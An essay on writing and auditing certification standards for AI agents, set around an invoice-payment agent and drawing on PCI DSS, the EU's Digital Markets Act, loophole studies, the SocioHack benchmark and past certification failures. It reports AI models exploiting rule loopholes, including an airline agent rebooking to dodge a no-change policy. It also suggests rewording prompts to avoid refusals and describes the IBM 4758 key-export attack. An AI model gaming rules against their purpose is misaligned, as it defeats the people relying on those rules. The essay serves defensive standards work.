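The customised approach lets a firm set aside a requirement's wording if the firm achieves its purpose, but it generally doesn't let an assessor fail a firm that follows the wording and misses the purpose. The PCI Security Standards Council says firms on the defined approach can consult the objective as guidance, but that it "does not replace or supersede the Defined Approach Requirement". A separate column explains the purpose of each requirement, and it is not binding either.

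A manager might approve every firewall change without reading it. Under Requirement 1.2.2, the assessor examines the written procedures, identifies recent changes, interviews staff and checks the change records, which would all show approvals. The advice that approvers should know enough to understand a change's impact is in the guidance column. The assessor might still fault the firm on another condition of its change process, which has its own requirement, but not for missing the objective of 1.2.2.

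In a few cases, a firm on the defined approach must meet the purpose of a requirement. One is when it uses a compensating control, a substitute allowed when a documented technical or business constraint prevents the firm from meeting the requirement itself. The control must meet "the intent and rigor of the original PCI DSS requirement", and the assessor must review it every year. The PCI Security Standards Council says firms that simply choose to do something different must use the customised approach instead.

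Another is the word "periodically". Where the standard lets a firm decide how often to do something, the firm must show that the frequency it chooses is enough to make the activity effective and "to meet the intent of the requirement". The PCI Security Standards Council has a second type of targeted risk analysis for these decisions. In both cases, a firm that uses the freedom the standard gives it must show that it still meets the requirement's purpose.

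Some defined requirements also contain words that paperwork alone can't satisfy. For instance, staff responsibilities for network security must be "documented, assigned, and understood", and the assessor has to interview staff to check that they understand their responsibilities. Agent standards could easily do the same. If the approval requirement said that the approver must understand each action, an auditor could ask a clerk who had just approved a payment who would receive it.

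The asymmetry probably makes assessments more predictable, since a firm that follows the printed requirement knows what the assessor will check. Its drawback is that firms must prove their controls work only if they try something new instead of copying the text. Under a standard for agents with the same structure, auditors would no longer wrongly fail the vendor with the accountant, but they would still certify the vendor with the uninformative box.

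### Purpose statements and interpretive clauses

ISO's information security standards put requirements and their purposes in separate documents. ISO/IEC 27001 outlines the requirements, and ISO/IEC 27002 provides guidance (ISO, 2022). The 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27002 states a purpose for every control, according to Security Magazine.

Control 5.9 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to develop and maintain "an inventory of information and other associated assets, including owners" (ISO/IEC, 2022). According to the consultancy page High Table's *The Ultimate Guide to ISO 27002 Changes 2022*, the companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives the purpose as identifying those assets "in order to preserve their information security and assign appropriate ownership". A company could keep a complete inventory that its security staff never open. An auditor who noticed could cite the purpose in discussion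 with the company, but would need a "shall" requirement from ISO/IEC 27001 to record a failure.

A purpose statement takes very little effort to write. It helps honest readers choose sensible controls and gives later drafters a record of what the requirement was for, but it does not close any loopholes on its own.

An interpretive clause goes further by telling readers to interpret the words in light of the purpose. The EU has one in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that providers can use to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to providers of the models that pose the greatest risks, so it doesn't cover a company that only builds an invoice agent on someone else's model. Recital (i) tells signatories to read all their commitments "in light of the objective to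 assess and mitigate systemic risks". It gives the rapid pace of AI development as the reason for this "purposive interpretation".

The same recital gives good faith a smaller role, applying it to Appendix 1, which helps providers identify risks, and only "in instances of doubt". The European Commission's *General FAQ* uses the phrase to give signatories leniency. If they have not implemented every commitment immediately after signing, the EU's AI Office will consider them to be acting in good faith and will work with them. Neither text creates a general duty to follow the code in good faith that a regulator could use against a signatory that had satisfied the wording of every measure.

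The code also states that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, so a provider can't treat meeting its wording as a complete defence. Under recital (f), if a provider demonstrates "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" that are more efficient, the innovation should be recognised and considered for wider adoption. This is vaguer than the PCI customised approach because the recital doesn't specify what the provider must submit, who decides, or whether success excuses the provider from the original measure.

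However well it is drafted, an interpretive clause is also limited because it needs a word that is open to interpretation. An auditor can read "approve" to mean "approve after looking at the details", but would find it much harder to read "$10,000" to mean "$6,000".

### Bans on circumvention

The EU's Digital Markets Act (European Union, 2022) addresses that weakness directly. It imposes obligations on "gatekeepers", which are very large digital platforms, and the EU expected some of them to look for ways round the rules. Under Article 8(1), a gatekeeper's compliance measures must be "effective in achieving the objectives of this Regulation and of the relevant obligation". This adds a test that the PCI defined approach lacks, because a measure can look compliant and still fail it.

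Article 13 also bans a company from splitting up its services "in order to circumvent the quantitative thresholds" that help determine whether it is a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper may not engage in "any behaviour that undermines effective compliance" with its main obligations, whether that behaviour is contractual, commercial, technical or part of an interface's design. It also may not make users' choices unduly difficult, for example by presenting the options in a way that isn't neutral.

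The ban on splitting uses the words "in order to", so it depends on what the company was trying to do, while the ban on conduct that "undermines" compliance depends on the effect. Effect is the better test for AI agents. An agent may learn to split payments because small ones go through faster, even though nobody at the vendor intended it, and an auditor would find no motive. However, an effect test can also catch innocent conduct, such as paying a supplier in monthly instalments because the contract requires it.

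Such broad bans leave companies unsure what they may do. The Act reduces this uncertainty somewhat by letting a gatekeeper ask the European Commission whether its measures for certain obligations are effective, although the Commission can decline to answer. A certification scheme could do the same for vendors, but it would need staff to answer questions and would have to stand by their answers.

*Scare screens and dark patterns*, an analysis by the law firm Glade Michel Wirtz, calls the specific wording of the Act's obligations both a strength and a weakness. Precise rules are easier to apply but also easier to work around, so the Act also needs Article 13.

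A dispute with Apple gives some idea of how hard enforcement can be. According to Cartel Damage Claims' *Commission Finds Apple in Violation of DMA* (2025), the Commission found that Apple had restricted app developers' ability to tell customers about offers elsewhere and sell to them there. Under one set of terms, Apple charged up to 17 per cent on purchases within seven days of a customer following a link out of an app. The Commission found a breach of Article 5(4), one of the specific obligations, so the case does not clearly show what an anti-circumvention clause adds.

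The Commission also fined Apple €500 million. A year later, Coalition for App Fairness' *DMA Health Check* accused Apple of relabelling its fees and keeping a warning screen that deterred customers from following links. The coalition campaigns against Apple's terms, so its account is partisan. Wolters Kluwer's *Progress at the Expense of Accountability* reports that Apple's newly announced terms remove two of the fees, but criticises the Commission for negotiating outcomes without accountability. If a regulator that can impose fines on this scale needs more than a year to get a satisfactory change, an auditor who visits once a year should not expect a similar clause to work by itself.

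### Four drafts of the approval requirement

The drafts below apply these devices to the invoice agent. In all of them, a high-risk action is a payment over $10,000 or a change to a supplier's bank details. The figures are invented.

- **Bare wording:** "A human shall approve each high-risk action before the agent executes it."
- **Wording with a purpose:** "A human shall approve each high-risk action before the agent executes it, so that someone who understands the action can stop it if it is wrong. Auditors shall interpret this requirement in light of that purpose."
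- **Wording with a measurable outcome:** "Under normal working conditions, the approval process shall stop at least 95 per cent of wrong high-risk actions, and no more than 2 per cent of correct ones, before they take effect."
- **Wording with an anti-circumvention clause:** "A human shall approve each high-risk action before the agent executes it. The vendor shall ensure that neither it nor the agent divides, relabels or reroutes actions, or presents them to the approver, in a way that undermines effective approval."

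| Evasion | Bare | Purpose | Outcome | Anti-circumvention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The box omits the payee and the amount | Open | Closed, if the auditor will argue the point | Closed | Closed |
| The customer gives one clerk two hundred boxes a day | Open | Arguable | Closed | Open, because the vendor did not cause it |
| A $12,000 payment becomes two of $6,000 | Open | Arguable if both pay one invoice, otherwise open | Open | Closed |
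| The vendor relabels a payment as an "account adjustment" | Open | Closed | Open | Closed |
| The vendor tells clerks to take extra care during the audit | Open | Open | Open | Open |

The purpose draft is the easiest improvement on the bare wording. Its second sentence matters more than the statement of purpose, because it requires the auditor to use that purpose when deciding what counts as approval. The draft still depends on the auditor being willing to argue with a paying client about whether a clerk "understands" a payment.

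The outcome draft replaces that argument with a count. Since real forgeries are rare, the auditor has to plant false invoices among the real ones. If the clerks catch all 59 planted invoices, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least 95 per cent of such invoices. Clerks who catch 95 per cent would get a perfect score only about 4.8 per cent of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times). A test with 20 planted invoices is much weaker, since clerks who catch only 87 per cent would have a 6 per cent chance of a perfect score. Planting 59 invoices over two working weeks means adding about six a day to the clerk's two hundred. The auditor also has to make them convincing and ensure that nobody pays one by accident. The calculation assumes that the planted invoices are as hard to spot as real forgeries.

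The 2 per cent limit on stopping correct payments prevents a clerk from scoring 100 per cent by rejecting everything. The outcome draft is also the only one under which the vendor whose accountant checks payments while the bank holds them passes, because it applies when a payment takes effect.

However, the outcome draft doesn't mention a human, so a vendor could meet it by having a second AI model check the payments. If the standard's writers only wanted to stop bad payments, this is a legitimate improvement. If they also wanted a person to be responsible for each payment, they have left out an important feature, which is the mistake ISO/IEC warn about.

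The anti-circumvention draft deals best with thresholds and labels, where the other drafts are weakest. It does little about a screen designed in good faith that an overworked clerk has stopped reading. It also requires the auditor to decide what "undermines" approval, a judgement that tax authorities have found difficult under anti-avoidance rules.

None of the drafts prevents an agent from behaving differently during the audit. Adding a phrase to the anti-circumvention draft could forbid this, but the auditor would still have to detect it.

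A standard can combine the devices:

"A human shall approve each high-risk action before it takes effect, or the vendor shall show that another control protects the customer at least as well. In either case, the process shall stop at least 95 per cent of wrong high-risk actions and no more than 2 per cent of correct ones. The vendor shall ensure that neither it nor the agent divides, relabels or reroutes actions in a way that undermines this protection."

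The words "in either case" remove the asymmetry in PCI DSS, because a vendor that uses ordinary human approval must also achieve the result. But every vendor must then pay for the planted invoices, including small vendors that chose human approval because it looked simple. A scheme that can't afford this could plant invoices at a random sample of vendors each year and rely on the purpose draft for the rest, as long as no vendor knows in advance whether it is in the sample.

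## Searching a draft for loopholes before it is published

The combined draft deals with most of the evasions considered so far, but vendors will look for others. For example, a supplier's AI agent could send two invoices for $6,000 instead of one for $12,000. The draft forbids the vendor and its agent to divide a payment, but in this case the supplier's agent has divided it.

A drafter who finds a loophole before publication can fix it by changing a sentence. After publication, a change also affects every vendor that has built its product around the old wording.

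### People and ambiguous rules

Psychologists have studied loopholes as a form of intentional misunderstanding. *Loopholes* (Bridgers, Ullman and colleagues, 2025) begins with a Cossack cavalry unit whose officers ordered it to block marching mill workers in 1917. The riders formed a line but sat still while the marchers ducked under the horses. In one of the paper's studies, participants predicted that people are most likely to use a loophole when their goals conflict with the other person's and refusing outright would have bad consequences for them. A vendor is in this position if it finds an approval requirement expensive but would lose its certificate by ignoring it.

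Finding loopholes is an ordinary skill. *Learning Loopholes*, which reports four studies with 733 participants, found that children start using loopholes at around five or six. In *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior*, Murthy, Parece and colleagues (2023) asked 52 American adults to invent loopholes in everyday instructions, and 77.4 per cent of the answers were valid. A drafter can therefore start by asking colleagues to spend an afternoon looking for loopholes in the draft.

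Ambiguity also affects people who would otherwise comply. Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, paid participants to move a circle past a traffic light on a screen. The rule was to wait for green, but waiting cost money and nobody punished those who went early. When the light changed straight from red to green, 58 per cent waited. When a yellow light appeared three seconds before the green, only 39 per cent did. The share who jumped the red light stayed the same, so the drop came from people who would probably have obeyed a clearer signal. The participants were individuals and the sums were small, but vague wording may similarly reduce compliance with a standard among those willing to follow it.

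### Agents that find loopholes themselves

Murthy and colleagues gave the same task to language models. The best of them, GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date, produced valid loopholes 59.9 per cent of the time.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested whether newer models would use a loophole when it served a goal. They told each model to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible while complying with the user's requests. When the user asked for "some", Llama-3.1-70B handed over one object in 318 of 480 trials, although in a separate test it always predicted that the user wanted more than one. It gave no more when it had 10,000 objects or when the objects were cheap. A drafter shouldn't assume that an agent will ignore a loophole when it has little to gain from using it.

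The same researchers tested sentences that combine "and" with "or". A standard might require approval for payments that are "urgent and foreign or over $10,000". A non-urgent payment of $12,000 needs approval if this means "(urgent and foreign) or over $10,000", but not if it means "urgent and (foreign or over $10,000)". Stronger models sometimes switched between such readings to get a better result, but even the best did not come close to doing so every time.

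In those experiments, the researchers supplied the conflicting goal. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Anthropic's report on that model's abilities and risks, describes something similar that happened without one. The model was handling customer service for a simulated airline whose policy prohibited changes to basic economy bookings. It sometimes cancelled a booking and made a new one, reasoning that this was not a "modification". It also found that passengers could upgrade their cabin and that higher cabins allowed changes, so it upgraded the customer and then changed the flight.

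Anthropic then added wording to say that the intent was to prevent any path to a modification, and the behaviour stopped. It advises companies to write policies precisely, especially when they want to prevent an outcome and not just a particular method. The company gives no figures for the fix, which concerned one model and one set of policies. Still, a statement of purpose may do more in an agent's instructions than in an audit, because the agent processes it before acting. (No wording will help with an agent that breaks written rules outright.)

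### How SocioHack works

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, the closest thing so far to a test of loophole searching. The benchmark contains 72 simulated rule systems. The researchers rebuilt 32 from real regulations, in areas such as insider trading, drug patents and air fares, and removed the fixes that regulators later made. Another 20 are invented institutions with planted loopholes, and the last 20 move those loopholes into fictional worlds such as a magical academy.

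The researchers used reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. Each round went as follows:

1. The model read the rules, the scoring criteria and any patches so far, and wrote six plans for getting a high score.
2. A second AI model, the simulator, translated each plan into actions from a fixed list, worked out the consequences and added up the points. The first model could not see the list or the formulas behind the consequences.
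3. A plan that broke a patch or was malformed earned a reward of 0. A valid plan earned 0.5, or 1 if it beat the best score so far, plus a bonus between 0 and 1 for its rank among the valid plans.
4. Training made plans with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.
5. The system wrote a patch against each successful loophole and added it to the rules for the next round.

Suppose the best score so far is 100. Of six plans, three break a patch and earn 0, and the other three score 120, 90 and 60. Those three earn 2, 1 and 0.5, including ranking bonuses of 1, 0.5 and 0. The average over all six is about 0.58, so training favours the plans that scored 120 and 90. Since the model gains nothing from a plan that an existing patch forbids, it has to find another way to score.

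After ten rounds, or 60 plans, the researchers compared the results with the fixes they had removed. Recall is the share of those fixes whose matching loophole the model had found. Precision is the share of the model's strategies that matched a fix. They gave three other search methods the same budget of 60 plans.

| Search method | Recall, real rules | Precision, real rules | Recall, planted loopholes | Recall, fictional worlds |
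|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Writing 60 plans at once, with no feedback | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Prompting repeatedly with the patches shown | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations but not on the other two sets. The second row may be more useful to a standards body than the first, because asking an untrained model for 60 plans requires no special equipment. This recovered more than half of the fixes that had taken regulators years of experience to make.

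A standards body that can afford to train a model may not have to retrain it for each draft. Liu and colleagues trained a model only on the real regulations, and it beat models trained directly on the planted and fictional sets by more than 15 points. The comparison uses the best of several saved versions of that model, which somewhat inflates its score.

The main model, Qwen3-30B, was modest by the standards of late 2026. Four other open models, all smaller, recovered 46 to 52 per cent of the historical fixes.

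### One loophole in detail

In the air fare system, a traveller earned a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The airline could suspend frequent flyer accounts or confiscate miles if the traveller broke its terms.

The model's plan used "hidden city" tickets. A flight from A to C through B sometimes costs less than a flight from A to B, so a traveller going to B buys the longer ticket and skips the last leg. The plan recommended carry-on luggage only, because a checked bag would go on to C. It also advised against linking a frequent flyer account to the booking, because that would make the pattern easier for the airline to detect. According to Liu and colleagues, this one plan matched nine of the ten fixes they had removed.

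None of this requires much ingenuity, and travellers have used such tickets for years, so the model may have learned about them in training. The same problem affects all the results on real regulations, because the training data probably includes discussions of old loopholes. The fictional worlds partly avoid it, since the model could not have been trained on a magical academy's rules. A new agent standard won't have a published history of evasion either, so the recall of 51 to 61 per cent in the last column is probably a better guide for its drafters.

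### Why patching did not finish the job

Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds on five of the real rule systems, and the model kept finding loopholes throughout. In the air fare system, it found 65 loopholes, and the rules gained 54 patches. Later plans often scored lower but kept the same trick in language that looked more compliant.

According to the researchers, many patches blocked the visible way of scoring points but left the underlying mechanism in place. In the airline case that Anthropic reported, a patch against cancelling and rebooking would leave the cabin upgrade loophole open, while a ban on modifications by any route would cover both.

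Multiplying the scoring penalties by up to 20 did not solve the problem either. The first loophole took longer to appear, but the model still recovered most of the historical fixes.

The models' own safeguards also did little. The model often refused when told to "hack this system and find a loophole". It almost never refused when asked only for a high score, even though it then produced the same kind of strategy. When asked to review its own strategies, it flagged 37 per cent of the loopholes as exploitative.

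### How far to trust the numbers

No real airline or regulator took part in SocioHack. A simulator determined what each plan would achieve, and its results might not hold in practice. Human annotators checked how the simulator had translated 64 plans into actions, but not the consequences it predicted. The translation was judged reasonable in 89.8 per cent of their labels.

An AI judge also decided whether a strategy matched a historical fix. It agreed with the human labels on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Two annotators working separately had agreed on only 83 per cent, and a third person settled the rest. The judge was therefore about as reliable as could be expected, but people often disagree about whether two descriptions concern the same loophole. In three of its seven errors, the judge credited a plan that only did what the fix required.

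Gemini 3 Flash served as simulator, patch writer and judge, so a blind spot in it could affect all three roles. The list of historical fixes is also incomplete, so a strategy that matched none of them could be a new loophole or nonsense. Liu and colleagues suggest stress-testing rules this way before they take effect, but describe the output as hypotheses that experts must check.

### A search procedure for drafters

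Drafters can adapt the same loop without training a model:

1. **Write down the purpose.** For the approval requirement, it might be that the customer doesn't pay money it does not owe, and that a named person answers for each large payment.
2. **Generate implementations that meet the text and defeat the purpose.** Each should be concrete enough to build, including what the screen shows and what the agent does. Searchers should include people who know how vendors cut costs and several different AI models. Because blunt requests for loopholes may meet refusals, a drafter can instead give the model the text and ask for the cheapest design that would pass an audit.
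3. **Sort them.** An experienced auditor should decide which designs really comply. Some will turn out to serve the purpose in an unexpected way, like the accountant who checks payments while the bank holds them, and the text should allow those.
4. **Fix or accept each remaining loophole.** The drafter records the reason for accepting one.
5. **Repeat with the new text.** A fix can create another loophole, so fresh searchers should see the whole requirement and not just the changed sentence.

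Liu and colleagues used ten types of loophole to design their planted cases. The types also make a good checklist for the second step. Here they are, applied to the combined draft of the approval requirement with invented examples:

| Type | A design that might pass |
|---|---|
| Manipulating a count | The vendor counts duplicate invoices, which are easy to catch, as most of the "wrong actions". |
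| Creating problems to solve | The agent proposes absurd payments so that clerks can stop them and raise the score. |
| Changing a label or identity | The agent creates a new supplier record instead of changing the old one's bank details. |
| Optimising one part | Each department clears its queue quickly and assumes that another one checks the supplier. |
| Choosing between rules | The vendor uses the loosest definition of "approve" in any standard it follows. |
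| Using a vague word | A manager gives one approval in January for all of a supplier's payments that year. |
| Shifting costs in time | The vendor pays for extra checkers until the audit ends. |
| Staying near a threshold | The agent asks suppliers to invoice in amounts of $9,999. |
| Improving only what auditors see | The screen stays open for 30 seconds, so the log shows a 30-second review. |
| Acting together | The supplier's agent splits the invoice, so the vendor's agent has nothing to divide. |

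A drafter can also look for ambiguity by asking several models whether the same borderline designs comply. Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited in *Mind the Gap* (2026), studied the written specifications that developers use to train models and found that strong disagreement between models' behaviour in difficult scenarios predicted problems in the specification. This method is good at finding vague words, but it will miss evasions of a clear threshold, because every model will agree that $9,999 is less than $10,000.

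The new supplier record in the third row shows how to choose a fix. Adding "creating a supplier record counts as changing bank details" would stop that design, but the agent could then send the money through a payment service. A fix aimed at the mechanism would cover both routes by defining a high-risk action as any action that sends money to an account the customer has not verified. It would also add an approval for every new supplier to the workload of a clerk who already gets two hundred approval boxes a day, so the drafter might raise the dollar threshold to compensate.

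To address split invoices, the standard could require adding up all payments to one supplier within a week. A dishonest supplier could still invoice through two companies. The drafter might accept that risk because closing the loophole would require every customer to investigate who owns its suppliers.

### Deciding when to stop

Before the search starts, the drafter should decide which harm matters and how much searching is required. For example, the search could end when 59 fresh attempts in a row find no new loophole that could cost a customer more than $10,000. Searching until no loopholes are left is a poor rule, since SocioHack's searches were still finding new ones after 100 rounds.

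As with the 59 planted invoices, a run of 59 attempts that found no serious loophole would be unlikely if each attempt had even a 5 per cent chance of finding one. This assumes the attempts are independent, but 59 answers from one model to one prompt are likely to resemble each other. Using different people, models and prompts helps make the attempts more independent.

Two separate teams can also estimate how many loopholes they have both missed. Suppose one finds 20 serious loopholes, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 per cent. If it found the same share of all serious loopholes, its 15 are 60 per cent of the total, which is therefore 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because a loophole that is hard for one team to spot is usually hard for the other.

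Drafters can test how well their search works using SocioHack's design. They take an older standard that its writers have since amended, remove the amendments, and see how many of the problems those amendments fixed their searchers rediscover. If the searchers find only a third, then finding nothing in the final round on the new draft is weak evidence that no loopholes remain.

### Whether to publish the list

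A published list of evasive designs would help auditors recognise them but also help vendors copy them. Liu and colleagues faced a similar choice, and described types of loophole and how they work but withheld detailed strategies that someone could use against rules still in force.

Examples of evasion may also encourage it. In the traffic light experiment, Molleman and colleagues showed some participants another person moving three seconds before the light turned green. Compliance fell as far as it had with the yellow light. The effect may be smaller for a standards body's list of warnings, because reading about evasion is different from watching someone get away with it.

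The standards body can safely publish the loopholes it has closed and its reasons for the final wording, which help auditors interpret the text. A confidential list for auditors is a reasonable compromise for the loopholes it has accepted. Secrecy won't keep vendors from finding those loopholes for long, because a vendor can ask a capable model for 60 plans as easily as the drafter can.

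## Deciding what exactly is assessed

A vendor can keep the part of its product that might fail a requirement out of the assessment, even if the requirement itself has no loophole. Every assessment has a scope, which states what the auditor will examine. Suppose the invoice vendor submits the component that reads invoices but leaves out the one that sends payments. The auditor doesn't examine the approval box, and the certificate is accurate about everything it covers. A customer who sees "certified" beside the product's name will probably assume that the certificate covers payments too.

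### How a vendor's document sets the target in Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, from smart cards to operating systems. The vendor writes a security target, a document that describes the product's security features and the claims the vendor makes for them. The target of evaluation is the exact product and version those claims cover. The vendor can also claim that the product meets a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one class of product. The vendor then pays a laboratory to check the claims, and a product that passes receives an evaluation assurance level between EAL1 and EAL7.

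The evaluation assurance level (EAL) indicates how thoroughly the laboratory checked the claims, not how much protection they offer. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, the operating systems researcher Jonathan Shapiro imagines a customer who needs software that paints the screen black. Software that very reliably paints it red could still earn EAL4.

Shapiro was writing about Windows 2000, which reached EAL4 in October 2002. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) oversaw such evaluations in the United States. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the evaluation covered three editions with Service Pack 3 and one further fix. Microsoft claimed conformance to an operating-system protection profile that assumed "a relatively benign environment". In that environment, ordinary users might try to exceed their permissions, but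 administrators were competent and honest, one organisation managed the whole network, and only authorised people could physically reach the machines.

Few customers ran Windows that way. The protection profile, which Shapiro quotes, was not meant to protect against "determined attempts by hostile and well funded attackers", so a company that connected its computers to the internet faced threats the evaluation had left out. Shapiro concedes that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time.

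He also compares EAL4 to an accounting audit in which nobody checks the numbers. That seems too harsh, because NIAP records that the laboratory ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations and devised further tests of its own. The laboratory may have done sound work, but it was answering an easier question than the one most buyers had.

Buyers could easily miss this. Microsoft's *Overview* claimed that the certification covered "the broadest set of real world scenarios" yet achieved, though it acknowledged that certified products can have vulnerabilities. A more technical page, Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*, explained that the recommended settings were meant to achieve certification and that customers should test them first. Strictly speaking, a customer that changed those settings or installed the next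 security patch was running a system that nobody had evaluated.

### Payment terminals with a report nobody could read

The written requirements for card payment terminals did cover the weak point. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two models widely used in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both protected the banks' and merchants' cryptographic keys fairly well, but the customer's card details and PIN passed between the card and the terminal unencrypted.

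The Ingenico had a rear compartment for optional expansion cards, through which the researchers could reach the data line with a bent paperclip. They repeated the attack in a London shop for a BBC programme. A criminal with the same data could copy the card onto a magnetic strip and withdraw cash at a machine that still accepted the strip.

Visa's requirements gave manufacturers several alternatives, such as showing that inserting a PIN-stealing bug would take more than ten hours. APACS, the British banks' trade association, used a Common Criteria protection profile that required the Ingenico to resist the addition of "any PIN tapping device" to the terminal and its card reader. The written scope therefore included the line from the card. Either the laboratory overlooked the line or something in the evaluation excluded it, and the researchers could not find out which.

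Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012) report in *How Certification Systems Fail* that they could not find out which laboratory had evaluated the Ingenico terminal and were refused a copy of the evaluation report. A licensed laboratory had evaluated it, but no government body with the power to issue Common Criteria certificates had taken part. APACS called its approved terminals "Common Criteria evaluated", not "certified". The term was literally correct, but it hid the fact that the terminals had neither the government review nor the public report that come with a real certificate.

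Shopkeepers chose terminals from a list the banks had approved, but cardholders often bore the loss when a terminal failed. Banks also cited certification as evidence against customers who disputed transactions. Cardholders therefore had the strongest reason to read the scope of the evaluation, but they couldn't see it.

### The module boundary in FIPS 140-2

FIPS 140-2 is a US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and handles keys. NIST has since replaced it with FIPS 140-3. The vendor defines a boundary around the module, and an accredited laboratory tests what is inside it. The standard has four levels, each requiring stricter physical protection than the last.

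The IBM 4758, a device that banks used to guard their keys, shows what can happen just outside that boundary. It reached the highest level under the FIPS 140 series, with layers of tamper-detecting mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors. But Murdoch and colleagues explain that the evaluation did not include the banking software that determined how keys could leave the device. The software refused to export a strong 112-bit key under the protection of a weak 56-bit one. An attacker with access to its commands could get round this in three steps:

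1. The attacker had the device generate two 56-bit keys and found their values by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001.
2. The attacker joined them into one 112-bit key, because the software did not check that the two halves belonged together.
3. The attacker exported the bank's keys under the joined key and decrypted them.

None of this required touching the mesh.

In a simpler case, Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim sold encrypted USB drives with FIPS 140-2 Level 2 certificates. Around the start of 2010, the German security firm SySS showed that it could open the drives without the password. A program on the user's computer checked the password and then sent the drive a message to unlock. The message was the same for every password, so SySS wrote a tool that made the program send it whatever the user typed.

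At Level 2, the standard required approved encryption, a design that would show signs of physical tampering, and a check that the operator was authorised to use the module. The laboratories had validated the encryption module, and NIST initially thought the fault lay outside it, in the software that authorised decryption. NIST may have read the certificate correctly, but buyers wanted to keep strangers from reading the files on a lost drive, and that also required a working password check.

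The flaw known as DUHK ("Don't Use Hard-coded Keys") was inside the boundary. Cohney, Green and Heninger studied an old random number generator in *Practical State Recovery Attacks against Legacy RNG Implementations* (2017). Anyone who knows the generator's secret seed key and sees some of its output can predict the numbers that follow, including those a product uses as encryption keys. The researchers searched the public certification documents of hundreds of products and found twelve whose documents described a seed key written into the source code. They used this flaw to decrypt traffic from Fortinet VPN gateways.

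FIPS 140-2 required an approved generator, and this one was approved at the time. The standard also required the seed and the seed key to differ, but the rules for the generator did not specify how a vendor should produce the seed key. Laboratories tested the generator by supplying their own seed key and comparing the output with the correct values. A product that used the same seed key in every copy could pass because the test never used the product's own key. The twelve vendors had truthfully described the fixed key in their documents, so anyone who read them could have found the problem.

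Murdoch and colleagues trace some of these problems to a distinction in a 1970 report on military computers by Willis Ware's task force. Design certification establishes that a product's safeguards work as intended. Installation certification establishes that they are present and working where the customer uses the product, and that the customer's procedures support them. Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certify designs, which is a more serious limitation for an agent than for a USB drive because the customer often connects an agent's tools and decides what it may do with them.

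### What counts as the agent under AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is aimed more directly at agents but doesn't define "AI agent", as the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor therefore decides what counts as an agent and which one to submit, with which tools, data flows and deployment context. Zeltser wrote before the 15 July 2026 release, but its requirements and controls still don't define the term. A separate scoping method determines which requirements apply to a given system.

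The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which publishes the standard, has proposed a definition elsewhere, in a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* suggests that the board's glossary define an AI agent as software that pursues an externally specified goal and can select, sequence and execute actions with some autonomy. An "agentic system" would be everything through which the agent operates, including its tools, memory, permissions and human oversight.

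The invoice product shows why a standard needs both terms. Its payment component sends whatever payments it is given and selects nothing, so it is part of the agentic system but isn't an agent under the proposed definition. A vendor could honestly leave it out when certifying "the agent", but not when certifying "the agentic system".

AIUC argues that neither an assessment of the underlying AI model alone nor a provider's general certificates can establish whether a configured deployment is properly controlled. This argument suits AIUC, whose standard assesses agentic systems while some rival standards assess management or models. The IBM device and the USB drives are still good reasons to accept it.

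Scope also includes the choice of controls. In the July release of AIUC-1, human approval for sensitive tool operations is optional. A vendor could therefore hold a certificate even if no auditor has assessed its approval step, or if it has none. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to treat a scope that just says "the agent" as a warning.

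### Whether a user's agent is a crawler

Definitions can also determine whether a standard applies to an agent. Website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. The Internet Engineering Task Force standardised the format in 2022 as RFC 9309. RFC 9309 describes crawlers as automated clients, such as search engines that follow links, and a browser as a client that displays a web page. An agent that fetches one page because its user asked a question resembles both a crawler and a browser.

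In August 2025, Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, accused the AI search company Perplexity of evading robots.txt. Cloudflare had set up new websites whose robots.txt files barred all bots, asked Perplexity about them and received detailed answers. It reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests came from software that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser.

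Perplexity replied that an agent acting on a user's request is not a crawler, because it fetches specific pages to answer that person and does not build up a store of them. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Google draws a similar distinction, and its documentation says that fetches triggered by users generally ignore robots.txt. But this distinction doesn't answer the accusation that Perplexity disguised its agent. If Cloudflare was right about the traffic and Perplexity was confident that its agent was entitled to the pages, it had no obvious reason to present the agent as Chrome.

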